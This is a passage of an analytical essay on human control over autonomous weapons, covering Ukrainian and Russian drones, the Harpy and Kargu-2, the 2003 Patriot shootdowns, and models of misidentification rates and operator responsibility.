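The Hornet matters most because Ukraine reportedly uses so many. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away and have AI direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (cited in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If he is right, the Hornet can carry out something close to command E, in which the operator names a class of object and a district. Zhluktenko instead describes a drone that stays in touch with its operator by satellite and uses target lock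 if the connection drops. Both men could be right, since the same drone may operate either way on different flights.

The Ukrainian ministry maintains that a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike. That could be true even if no human chooses the specific target. Someone who sends a Hornet to look for trucks along a road has decided to carry out a strike without deciding which truck to hit.

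Ukraine described more autonomy in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, than its general policy would suggest. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. Planners had chosen the bases beforehand, and parked bombers are hard to confuse with anything civilian, but by this account software made the final match between a stored description and an object.

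The boldest claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that, in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, ten small drones flew to the front in a "Terminator mode", searched for targets and attacked them with no link to any person. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones were sent afterwards to check the results, and the tally was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

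The claim that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers is not settled. It comes from one drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, speaking at a press event, but Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats the magazine's headline, which treats it as fact. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such systems. By Kokhanovskyy's description, there was no video. A later flight over a battlefield can find dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, but it can't easily show which weapon hit them or whether the drones also attacked somebody else. If the test happened as he describes, its legality depended wholly on the area being free of civilians, wounded soldiers and anyone trying to surrender, because the drones apparently made no exceptions.

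The main Russian candidate for a drone that selects its own targets is the V2U. DroneXL (2025) relays a New York Times editorial that described it as able to fly dozens of miles, identify and lock on to targets, and dive at them, "apparently" without an active human controller. The "apparently" matters because investigators who take apart a crashed drone can find out what its computer can do, but they will struggle to learn whether an operator approved a particular strike.

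Other surveys are more cautious. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described both sides as adding limited AI functions to drones on the way to fully AI-run ones. Bondar wrote in 2025 that Ukrainian systems did not typically find, select and engage targets by themselves, and the Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission. All three accounts predate the Hornet's large-scale use. In the autumn of 2026 President Zelensky warned that AI might make battlefield decisions as early as the following year. RBC-Ukraine's *Год до войны без людей* reported the arms industry's reply that most combat systems leave the decision to fire with a person. Terminal guidance is well documented, and software probably searches for targets in some long-range strikes. The claim that drones have killed people when nobody could watch or recall them rests on one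 developer's account.

### A picture that may be a minute old

Defenders of terminal guidance say that the decision remains human because a person picked the object. American policy similarly classes weapons that attack only operator-selected targets as semi-autonomous. One objection is that the operator approved an image, and the scene may have changed by the time the drone arrives.

A longer copy of the Times article, posted as *Ukranian Drones*, gives small drones a top speed of 70 miles an hour, or about 31 metres a second. A drone at that speed covers 400 metres in 13 seconds and 2,000 metres in 64. A person walks about 18 metres in 13 seconds and 90 metres in 64, so an operator who expects to lose the link has to look for civilians within 90 metres of the truck instead of 18, which is 25 times the area. Cars can reach the truck from much further away. A slower drone takes longer, and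 if the software has to search again for an object it has lost, the operator's last view of the scene may be several minutes old.

A minute is not long by military standards. An artillery shell can be in the air for about that long, and although nobody can call it back, nobody doubts that a human chose where to aim it. Planners approved the Belgrade coordinates weeks before the bombs fell. If relying on old information meant that a decision was no longer human, very few long-range strikes would count as human decisions.

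Unlike a shell, which lands where the gunner aimed, a guided drone follows its target. Suppose the pilot marks a truck on an empty road, and the truck then turns into a village market. The drone hits the right truck, but in the middle of the market, where the pilot might never have attacked it. The software kept track of the truck, but the pilot judged the risk to people nearby when the truck was still on the empty road.

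How much the pilot can see also matters. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a 20-kilometre strike on "what appeared to be a Russian tank", which the pilot said he could not have hit without the extra guidance. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026) quotes someone who praises a system because it can spot a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see. A pilot who approves a square around a few grey pixels has picked an object only in a limited sense, even if the picture is recent.

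The defenders are right about a parked gun in an open field, which the pilot has recognised and which nobody is likely to approach within a minute. Their case is much weaker for a moving vehicle near houses. There, a pilot who expects jamming has to treat the lock as the last chance to stop. If the pilot cannot be sure the street will stay clear for a minute, the pilot has to fly closer before locking or leave the vehicle alone. Pilots use the lock because they expect to lose the link, so being unable to call the drone back is a poor excuse for hitting a bystander who was in plain view.

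A pilot who had marked a lawful target would have a better defence if the tracker then jumped to a civilian car. Attention would turn to the commander who ordered the drone's use and to what the unit knew about how often the software makes that mistake. Any of this would be hard to prove. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings. The pilot's recording would end when the link failed, possibly before the tracker jumped.

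## Harpy and Kargu-2: a type of target in an area

At Borysivka a pilot picked one building, and the software only had to reach it. With the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s, the crew chooses only an area and a type of target (enemy radars), and the weapon finds a radar by itself. Of the orders given to the armed car, this is closest to command E, in which the operator marks out a district, names a class of vehicle and sets a time limit.

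### How a Harpy finds a radar

Air-defence crews use radar to find aircraft and guide missiles towards them. A working radar sends out radio pulses, so anyone with a suitable receiver can detect it and tell which direction the pulses come from. The Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft that carries such a receiver and an explosive charge. Its crew launches it from a canister on land or on a ship. It flies to the chosen area, circles there and compares incoming signals with its target profile, which can include the frequency of the pulses, their length and the gaps between them. When a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the source and explodes.

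*HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes a "fully autonomous and independent" fire-and-forget weapon. IAI adds on its website that a crew can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

The circling matters because air-defence crews often switch their radars off when they fear an attack. The Harpy can stay over its area for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on a Red Cross website. A crew that keeps its radar off for that long is safe from the Harpy but can't use the radar against aircraft, so the weapon can be useful without hitting anything. If three radars in the area fit the profile, the Harpy will probably hit whichever one comes on first. The people who launched it won't know in advance which radar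 it will hit, or when.

### Does a launch choose a target?

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, says that the last human decision is to launch the Harpy, and that this is not a targeting judgment. The manufacturer disputed this in a June 2015 email to him, maintaining that there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when its weapons acquired targets and that no current system had the loitering mode he described. Saxon contrasted the email with the company's promotional text, in which several Harpies "autonomously suppress and destroy" radars across a wide area. The 2025 brochure supports Saxon's account. Perhaps the email referred to newer products, some of which give a person some control after launch.

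Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argue in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that trained operators have effective control over a fire-and-forget weapon, which they cannot recall, if they understand its limitations and how it will behave in a given environment. They object to any standard that requires a way to abort the attack, because nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling. But a slinger normally aims at somebody, while a Harpy crew may not know whether there is a radar in the area.

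How much a crew decides when it launches a Harpy depends on what it knows about the area. Suppose one crew has recent photographs of three enemy radar sites in a valley and good reason to think that nothing else there transmits a similar signal. That crew has approved three targets, even though it cannot say which of them the Harpy will hit. A second crew knows only that somebody in the valley has been shooting at aircraft. It relies on the weapon's target profile to make up for what it doesn't know, and has approved anything whose signal matches. Both crews launch the same weapon with the same settings, but only the first has made a targeting decision in much the same sense as a pilot who picks a truck.

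If the Harpy hit a civilian radar, the first crew could cite the photographs and its search for other transmitters. The second crew and the commander who let it launch with so little information would have to defend the profile.

### Why a radar is easier to pick out than a truck

A target profile is an approximation, as the Red Cross noted in a 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, and some approximations are much closer than others. A radar that guides missiles sends out a pattern of pulses suited to that task, and few civilian objects would send out the same pattern. An army truck, however, may come from the same factory as a delivery truck and differ from it only in its paint.

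Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons researcher, told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but that image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. He cited a study in which changing a single pixel altered how such software classified a picture. He said it was an open question how often such errors happen outside a laboratory.

People are even harder to identify as lawful targets. Software can look for uniforms and rifles, but Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that members of armed groups may wear civilian clothes and a farmer may carry a rifle to defend his land. Whether the farmer is a lawful target depends on what he is doing with the rifle and for whom, and a camera may not show either.

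A radar profile also has weaknesses. Airports, weather services and merchant ships use radar too, so the profile has to exclude their signals. IAI advertises a receiver with wide frequency coverage, which lets the Harpy detect more kinds of radar but also means the profile has more signals to exclude. If both armies have bought the same radar, the signal doesn't indicate which army is using it. The signal also doesn't show what is around the transmitter, so a Harpy would receive the same pulses from a radar in an empty field as from one in a hospital car park.

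The company's later Mini Harpy could help in the car park case. Lappin reports in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* that it combines radar homing with a camera and a person in the loop. The radar signal can reveal the site, and the operator can use the camera to see what is next to it.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

In April 2019, forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-backed government. The government drove them back in the first half of 2020 with a great deal of help from Turkey. That help included the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone from the Turkish company STM that carries an explosive charge to its target. Nasu notes that the Kargu-2, unlike the Harpy, is for use against people.

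The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described Haftar's retreat in a report that March. It wrote that remotely piloted combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

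Two months later the passage made headlines. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya. It added that, if confirmed, this might be the first known killing by a weapon based on machine learning. Axios was unsure whether anyone had died but thought the UN experts had implied it.

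The report establishes much less than that. Because of the word "or", the sentence would be true even if the piloted aircraft had carried out all of those attacks. The statement about programming describes what the drones could do without a data link, but an operator may still pick the target for a drone that can attack without one. The panel gives no footnote for that statement and no date for any Kargu-2 attack, and its annex on the Kargu-2 is only an infographic about the weapon. 27 March 2020, the date often given for the episode, is when the prime minister announced the offensive. The panel's table of arms deliveries lists the Kargu-2 under 27 May.

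The report doesn't say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The "significant casualties" mentioned in its next paragraph are Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, missile-carrying vehicles that the drones were destroying. In its article, The Verge mistook these for casualties among his troops.

Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said we don't necessarily know if it did. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, so it is hard to attribute any particular death to a drone. McDonald's reading is closer to the text of the panel's report, which is fairly good evidence that Turkey supplied Kargu-2s but weak evidence about how anyone used them.

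As with the Russian V2U, outsiders can't easily tell whether an operator approved a strike. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes the "scant technical detail" and suggests that the drones may only have locked on to objects and tracked them, as the Ukrainian ones do. Records from the control station or testimony from whoever launched the drones might settle the matter.

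The panel's table also lists a Harpy, under 6 April 2020. Everyone agrees that the Harpy can search for targets by itself, but this entry attracted almost no attention, possibly because the weapon targets radars and has done so for decades.

### What the maker said

STM denied that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. The EurAsian Times quotes the company's Ozgur Guleryuz as saying that the Kargu-2 used autonomy only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". He added that a human should be in the loop and that autonomous technology was "not there yet". In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejects the UN account and says that Turkish forces have a clear mechanism for giving the final order. STM's product page, *KARGU*, now states that the operator performs the strike from start to finish.

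These statements deserve some weight because STM knows what its software does, but both the company and the Turkish government had an obvious interest in making them. STM had also advertised the drone differently. The Verge quoted its earlier description, in which onboard machine-learning software lets the Kargu-2 respond to targets such as a vehicle or a person. STM says that a later product, a drone swarm, automatically matches drones with categories of target, such as personnel or vehicles. This doesn't show what happened in 2020, but it does make it harder to believe that the company keeps software out of targeting on principle.

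Guleryuz's own list also implies that software that can tell humans from animals and vehicles already does the easier part of identifying a target. The harder part is telling a soldier from a shepherd, which the law of war requires the attacker to do.

### Counting the wrong attacks

UNIDIR expected drones like these to fail "constantly" in a complicated environment, but gave no error rates. As with the armed car's command E, heavy civilian traffic could cause such failures even with fairly good software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon is ordered to attack enemy trucks in an area that contains 5 of them and 2,000 civilian vehicles. Its software recognises 90% of the enemy trucks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for enemy trucks. The weapon examines every vehicle once and attacks every match.

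On average it makes 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 correct attacks and 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 wrong ones. About 82% of its attacks (20 out of 24.5) therefore hit civilian vehicles, even though the software classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly.

Now suppose the commander finds out where the trucks are and draws a smaller area that contains all 5 of them but only 50 civilian vehicles. The weapon again makes 4.5 correct attacks on average but only 0.5 wrong ones, so one attack in ten is now wrong.

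For the general case, let M be the number of enemy trucks that the weapon examines and C the number of civilian vehicles. Let h be the share of enemy trucks it recognises and f the share of civilian vehicles it mistakes for them. It then makes hM correct attacks and fC wrong ones on average, so

share of wrong attacks = fC / (hM + fC).

Dividing the correct attacks by the wrong ones gives (h/f) × (M/C). The first factor, h/f, depends mostly on the software. Here it is 90, because an enemy truck is 90 times as likely to produce a match as a civilian vehicle. The second factor, M/C, depends on where and when the commander sends the weapon. In the large area there are 400 civilian vehicles for each enemy truck, so wrong attacks would outnumber correct ones by more than four to one.

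Recognising more of the enemy trucks would barely help. Even if the software found all 5 in the large area, 80% of the attacks would still be wrong. To lower that share to 10% without improving recognition, the engineers would have to cut the rate of false matches from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4,000.

A smaller area doesn't automatically help either. If the commander halves the large area at random, the remaining half will contain on average 2.5 enemy trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The number of wrong attacks falls from 20 to 10, which is an improvement, but the share of attacks that are wrong stays at 82%. That share fell to 10% in the earlier example of a smaller area because the commander had learned where the trucks were. A limit on area makes an order more precise, but it makes the order more accurate only if it is based on information about the enemy.

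The formula makes several assumptions:

- The weapon can attack as often as it finds a match. A Harpy or a Kargu-2 explodes the first time, so 24 or 25 attacks would require about that many drones. If only one drone goes and it meets the vehicles in random order, the chance that its single attack is wrong is still about four in five.
- The error rates from testing also hold in the area. A rate of 1% might come from one model of van that the software nearly always gets wrong. If a bakery in the area runs 60 of those vans, there may be about 60 wrong attacks instead of 20.
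- The weapon examines each vehicle once. If it looks at every vehicle ten times, and each look carries a separate 1% chance of error, almost 10% of the civilian vehicles will match at least once. That means about 191 wrong attacks.

Designers could use repeated looks to reduce wrong attacks by requiring two matches before an attack. If the errors were independent, the average would fall to 0.2 wrong attacks, with about 4 correct ones. Real errors are rarely that independent, because a van that looks like an army truck will usually still look like one a second later.

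### A longer search

Time matters because vehicles move. Suppose the weapon starts in the smaller area, which holds 5 enemy trucks and 50 civilian vehicles. Every hour, 100 more civilian vehicles drive in, but no more enemy trucks arrive. The table shows the total number of attacks since the start.

| Hours of searching | Civilian vehicles examined | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks | Share wrong |
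|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 150 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 550 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 9 | 950 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

The later hours are worse than the totals suggest, because the weapon has examined all 5 enemy trucks at the start and every attack after that hits a civilian vehicle. The order was tolerable at noon, but by one o'clock following it means attacking only civilian traffic.

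If enemy trucks also keep arriving, the share of wrong attacks settles at a level that depends on the mix of new traffic. With one enemy truck for every 100 new civilian vehicles, the weapon makes 0.9 correct attacks and 1 wrong attack an hour, so slightly more than half would be wrong in the long run.

A Harpy's nine hours over its area are less alarming than nine hours in this table, because new civilian radars would enter the area at far below the table's rate of 100 an hour, and very few of them would match a good profile. A time limit that suits one type of target may be far too long for another, so the proposals in the Geneva negotiations would limit target type, area and duration together.

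### At sea, in the desert and in a city

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions don't set an acceptable share of wrong attacks, but the arithmetic helps test whether a commander could honestly claim to have followed them. It is hard to see how a commander who expected four out of five attacks to hit civilians could make that claim.

The open sea is the easiest place to use this kind of order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an area holds 2 enemy warships and 10 merchant ships, and that the error rates are the same as for the trucks. About 5% of attacks would be wrong. In a busy strait with 400 merchant ships, 69% would be wrong, so a commander can't assume the order is safe just because the area is at sea. These percentages also don't measure how many people each mistake would kill. A wrong attack on a van may kill two people and one on a ferry several hundred,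 so even 5% might be too much if a ferry crosses the area every afternoon. Proportionality is simpler to judge on the open sea, because usually only the crew is near a warship.

A desert looks similar on a map, but almost everyone in it uses the same few roads. A commander who estimates the risk to civilians by dividing the number of civilian vehicles by the total area will get too low a figure, because the weapon searches the one road those vehicles share with the enemy's trucks. When an army retreats, families may well be fleeing along the same road.

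Nasu thinks that a commander can almost entirely avoid the problem of distinction by using a weapon like the Kargu-2 only where nobody expects civilians and after taking every feasible precaution to keep them out. He makes an exception for soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A routed army has many such soldiers, and the law protects them even though it allows attacks on soldiers who are retreating. Suppose that a weapon searches a stretch of desert that contains no civilians and 100 soldiers, 30 of whom are wounded or have surrendered. If the software recognises 90% of soldiers but can't detect which ones are wounded or have surrendered, it makes 63 lawful attacks and 27 unlawful ones, so 30% of its attacks are unlawful. A smaller area or a shorter search won't change that share. Nasu suggests that the software might treat a dropped weapon as a sign of surrender, though an injured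 soldier may be unable to drop his. He warns that knowingly using a system that can't spare these people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which the law forbids.

An order to attack any army truck in a city usually fails on distinction, because there are so many other vehicles. An order to attack a missile-guidance radar there might pass, since the profile could be good enough to find the radar among thousands of buildings, but it may then fail on proportionality. The crew doesn't know which radar the weapon will find, so the attack has to be acceptable wherever in the area a radar might be, including on the roof of a block of flats. The crew can honestly make that judgement if it knows the possible sites and has excluded the roofs, but not if it launched the weapon because it didn't know where the radars were.

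In the first example, the weapon finds 24 or 25 matches among 2,005 vehicles. If the radio link works, the weapon could send an operator a picture of each match, and the operator could check them all in a few minutes. Some pictures would be too poor to judge, and the operator could leave those vehicles alone. A commander who could have done this but didn't could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify the targets.

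## Patriot batteries in 2003: supervising automatic fire

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. Its crew may have about one minute to judge a target from a symbol on a radar screen, whereas an operator with a few minutes and a clear photograph of each truck can reject most wrong matches. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, although soldiers were supervising the system both times.

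### A command that switches on a mode

A Patriot crew switches on a mode that determines what the system does when its software classifies something on the radar as a threat, so the crew doesn't have to name a target in advance. Of the orders given to the armed car, this is most like command E, but it covers incoming missiles in the sky around the battery instead of trucks in the district. The order lasts as long as the mode stays on.

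Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system holds its fire until an operator authorises an attack. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and commanders would tolerate a lot of risk in a nuclear war. Patriot is used at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on found Patriot's software too "brittle" for that setting, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews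 should not use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley says the Army came out of the war overconfident and kept relying on automatic mode. He says he argued for caution in 1992 and "got nowhere".

### The Tornado: a crew with one minute

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radars, as the Harpy does. The crew fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

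The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the software made that classification. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. Its programmers had based the target profile on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the profile was very broad, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted it. The British inquiry thought that the Army should have narrowed the profile to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

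A reply to the query would have prevented the attack, but the aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code as a fallback, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The inquiry thought poor communications might explain this. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was on its own, not that the software could act without the crew.

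The crew had about one minute to decide. Training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats, but not Iraqi ones or the signs of a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

According to the British account, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, so a human approved this attack. The summary doesn't state which mode was on. But the crew's approval added very little to the software's classification, because nearly everything the crew knew about the object came from the same system.

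US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, without negligence, and disciplined nobody. The British list of contributory factors is longer and more convincing, and includes the broad profile, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and a route planned for the Tornado without allowing for the Patriot batteries. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, but transponders fail, and the battery had no other dependable way to recognise friendly aircraft.

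### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Two interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

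The activation, the last human act before the attack, was therefore an order to prepare. The man who gave it either didn't know that the automatic mode was on or forgot. The standby procedure put a human act between the classification and the launch but gave that act a misleading name, and a soldier who hears "ready" has no particular reason to ask whether the target is real.

Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, gives the same sequence but suggests a different intent. It says the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, ordered the battery to "launch status", and violated the procedures for doing so. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* goes further, saying an operator fired two missiles, but it also mistakenly assigns the Army's battery to the Navy. Hawley's version deserves more weight because it is the most specific and because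 the Army had asked his laboratory to study the human side of both shootdowns.

If the same interference affected both radars, the second battery's report added no evidence to the first, though it may have looked like confirmation. The circular check of the Belgrade coordinates had much the same flaw.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the attack after the launch, although the board believed he had enough evidence by then. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. White's father said Navy officials had told him that the interceptors destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. If so, the director would have had about ten seconds to discover that his order had started an attack, realise that the track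 was false and abort. The board had a better case against the order itself, because a person in his position should know which mode the batteries are in, although a procedure that relies on remembering this under pressure is a bad one.

Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible. The pilot's widow sued the manufacturer, Raytheon, in 2007.

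### What an approval or a veto is worth

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Over 30 days, batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight definite hits and one probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The board noted that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, but that the system's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks.

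Two wrong attacks in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%. But the batteries made only eleven engagements, so 18% of their engagements were wrong. The same effect appeared with the civilian trucks.

A human veto can reduce that share only if the human can tell the false alarms from the real ones. If a crew that distrusted the software but had no information of its own had rejected alarms at random half of the time in those eleven engagements, it would on average have spared one of the two aircraft and let through four or five of the nine missiles, leaving the share of wrong attacks at 18%.

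Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without giving enough weight to other evidence. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Hawley found that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and not prepared its crews to oversee it. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked him how to keep soldiers vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

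It is harder to show that automation bias explains why the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. Automation bias means neglecting other evidence, and the crew had almost no other evidence. The Army had also trained the crew to trust the software, so calling that trust a bias treats an Army policy as a peculiarity of the crew. Automation bias would be a likely explanation if a crew fired even though a good independent source contradicted the software.

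Even with no other new information, a crew given another half-minute might have seen the Tornado level off or turn. But that delay would have been dangerous if the object had been a real missile heading for the battery. The choice of mode matters most when the crew freezes or loses its screen. Semi-automatic mode then holds fire, which spares an aircraft but lets a missile through, while automatic mode fires at either one.

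People may also fail to use a veto even when they have the information. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook friendly aircraft for a missile. Both aviators ejected safely. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The investigation found that the officer responsible gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

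### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, put a number on how much a human contributes. They mean causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on outcomes, rather than legal or moral blame. Their formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is what finally happens to an object: the system engages it or leaves it alone. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

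H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is therefore the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. Douer and Meyer attribute that remainder to the human. An operator who always follows the machine has a share of 0, and one whose decisions are unrelated to the machine's has a share of 1.

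If the machine gives the operator only a label, Y, the formula shortens to H(Z | Y) / H(Z). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar tracks 1,000 objects and the software labels 100 of them "missile", of which 95 really are missiles and 5 are friendly aircraft. The operator never fires at the other 900. For each of the 100 alarms, the operator has a clue from another instrument that is right only 70% of the time.

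Now suppose the clue indicates that an alarm is an aircraft. On average, it will do so wrongly for 28.5 of the 95 missiles (30%) and correctly for 3.5 of the 5 aircraft (70%). The clue therefore lowers the chance that the object is a missile only from 95% to about 89% (28.5 out of 32). A sensible operator will still fire unless hitting an aircraft is more than about eight times as bad as letting a missile through.

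Suppose that in only two of the 100 alarms the operator also hears from the pilot by radio, and so refuses to fire. The system then engages 98 of the 1,000 objects, and H(Z) is 0.463 bits. Given the label, no uncertainty remains about the other 900 objects. The operator approves 98% of the alarms, which leaves 0.141 bits of uncertainty per alarm. Alarms make up a tenth of the objects, so H(Z | Y) is 0.014 bits. The human's share is 0.014 / 0.463, or about 3%.

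Two other operators would have very different shares for the same 100 alarms. One has a perfect list of friendly flights and rejects exactly the five aircraft, while the other tosses a coin for each alarm and rejects about half.

| Operator | Alarms approved | Aircraft hit | Missiles let through | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak clue and two radio calls | 98 | 3 | 0 | 3% |
| Perfect list of friendly flights | 95 | 0 | 0 | 6% |
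| Tosses a coin | 50 on average | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 35% |

The best of these operators prevents every mistake but has a share of only 6%, because a good machine rarely needs correcting. The coin-tosser's share is nearly six times as large. The formula measures how often a human makes a difference, not whether the difference is for the better. A low share is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that an operator has only a nominal role.

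In Douer and Meyer's own results, the human's share depends mostly on how well the machine tells targets from other objects compared with the human. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive, by their measure, the human's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If the human is more than three times as sensitive, the human's share is almost 100%. When the two are equal, it is between 40% and 60% if both are good, and between 60% and 80% if both are poor. The share can also rise if the human and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. In one case, the machine was three times as sensitive, but an operator with very different priorities from those in the software had a share of 40% to 50% instead of less than 10%.

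They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, and that a person who contributes very little may be unfairly blamed. That seems true of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Their results also rest on the generous assumptions that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is and has information unrelated to the machine's. The Patriot crew had learned to trust the system rather than to spot its false alarms, and its information about aircraft came mainly from the battery itself.

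However, the model leaves out time, so it gives the same result for approving and vetoing. The two may well be equivalent when there is plenty of time, but they differ when there is only one minute, because more of the outcomes then depend on what the system does when nobody responds. Douer and Meyer also mention a first empirical analysis, which suggested that the model can predict how much responsibility people actually take on when they use a system.

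### Certifying the weapon instead

If a person with one minute contributes so little, it may be better to put the effort in earlier. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues for this in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), where she proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". She says people under time pressure overlook relevant information and make deadly mistakes. One of her examples is from 1994, when American fighter pilots with complete control of their missiles mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board.

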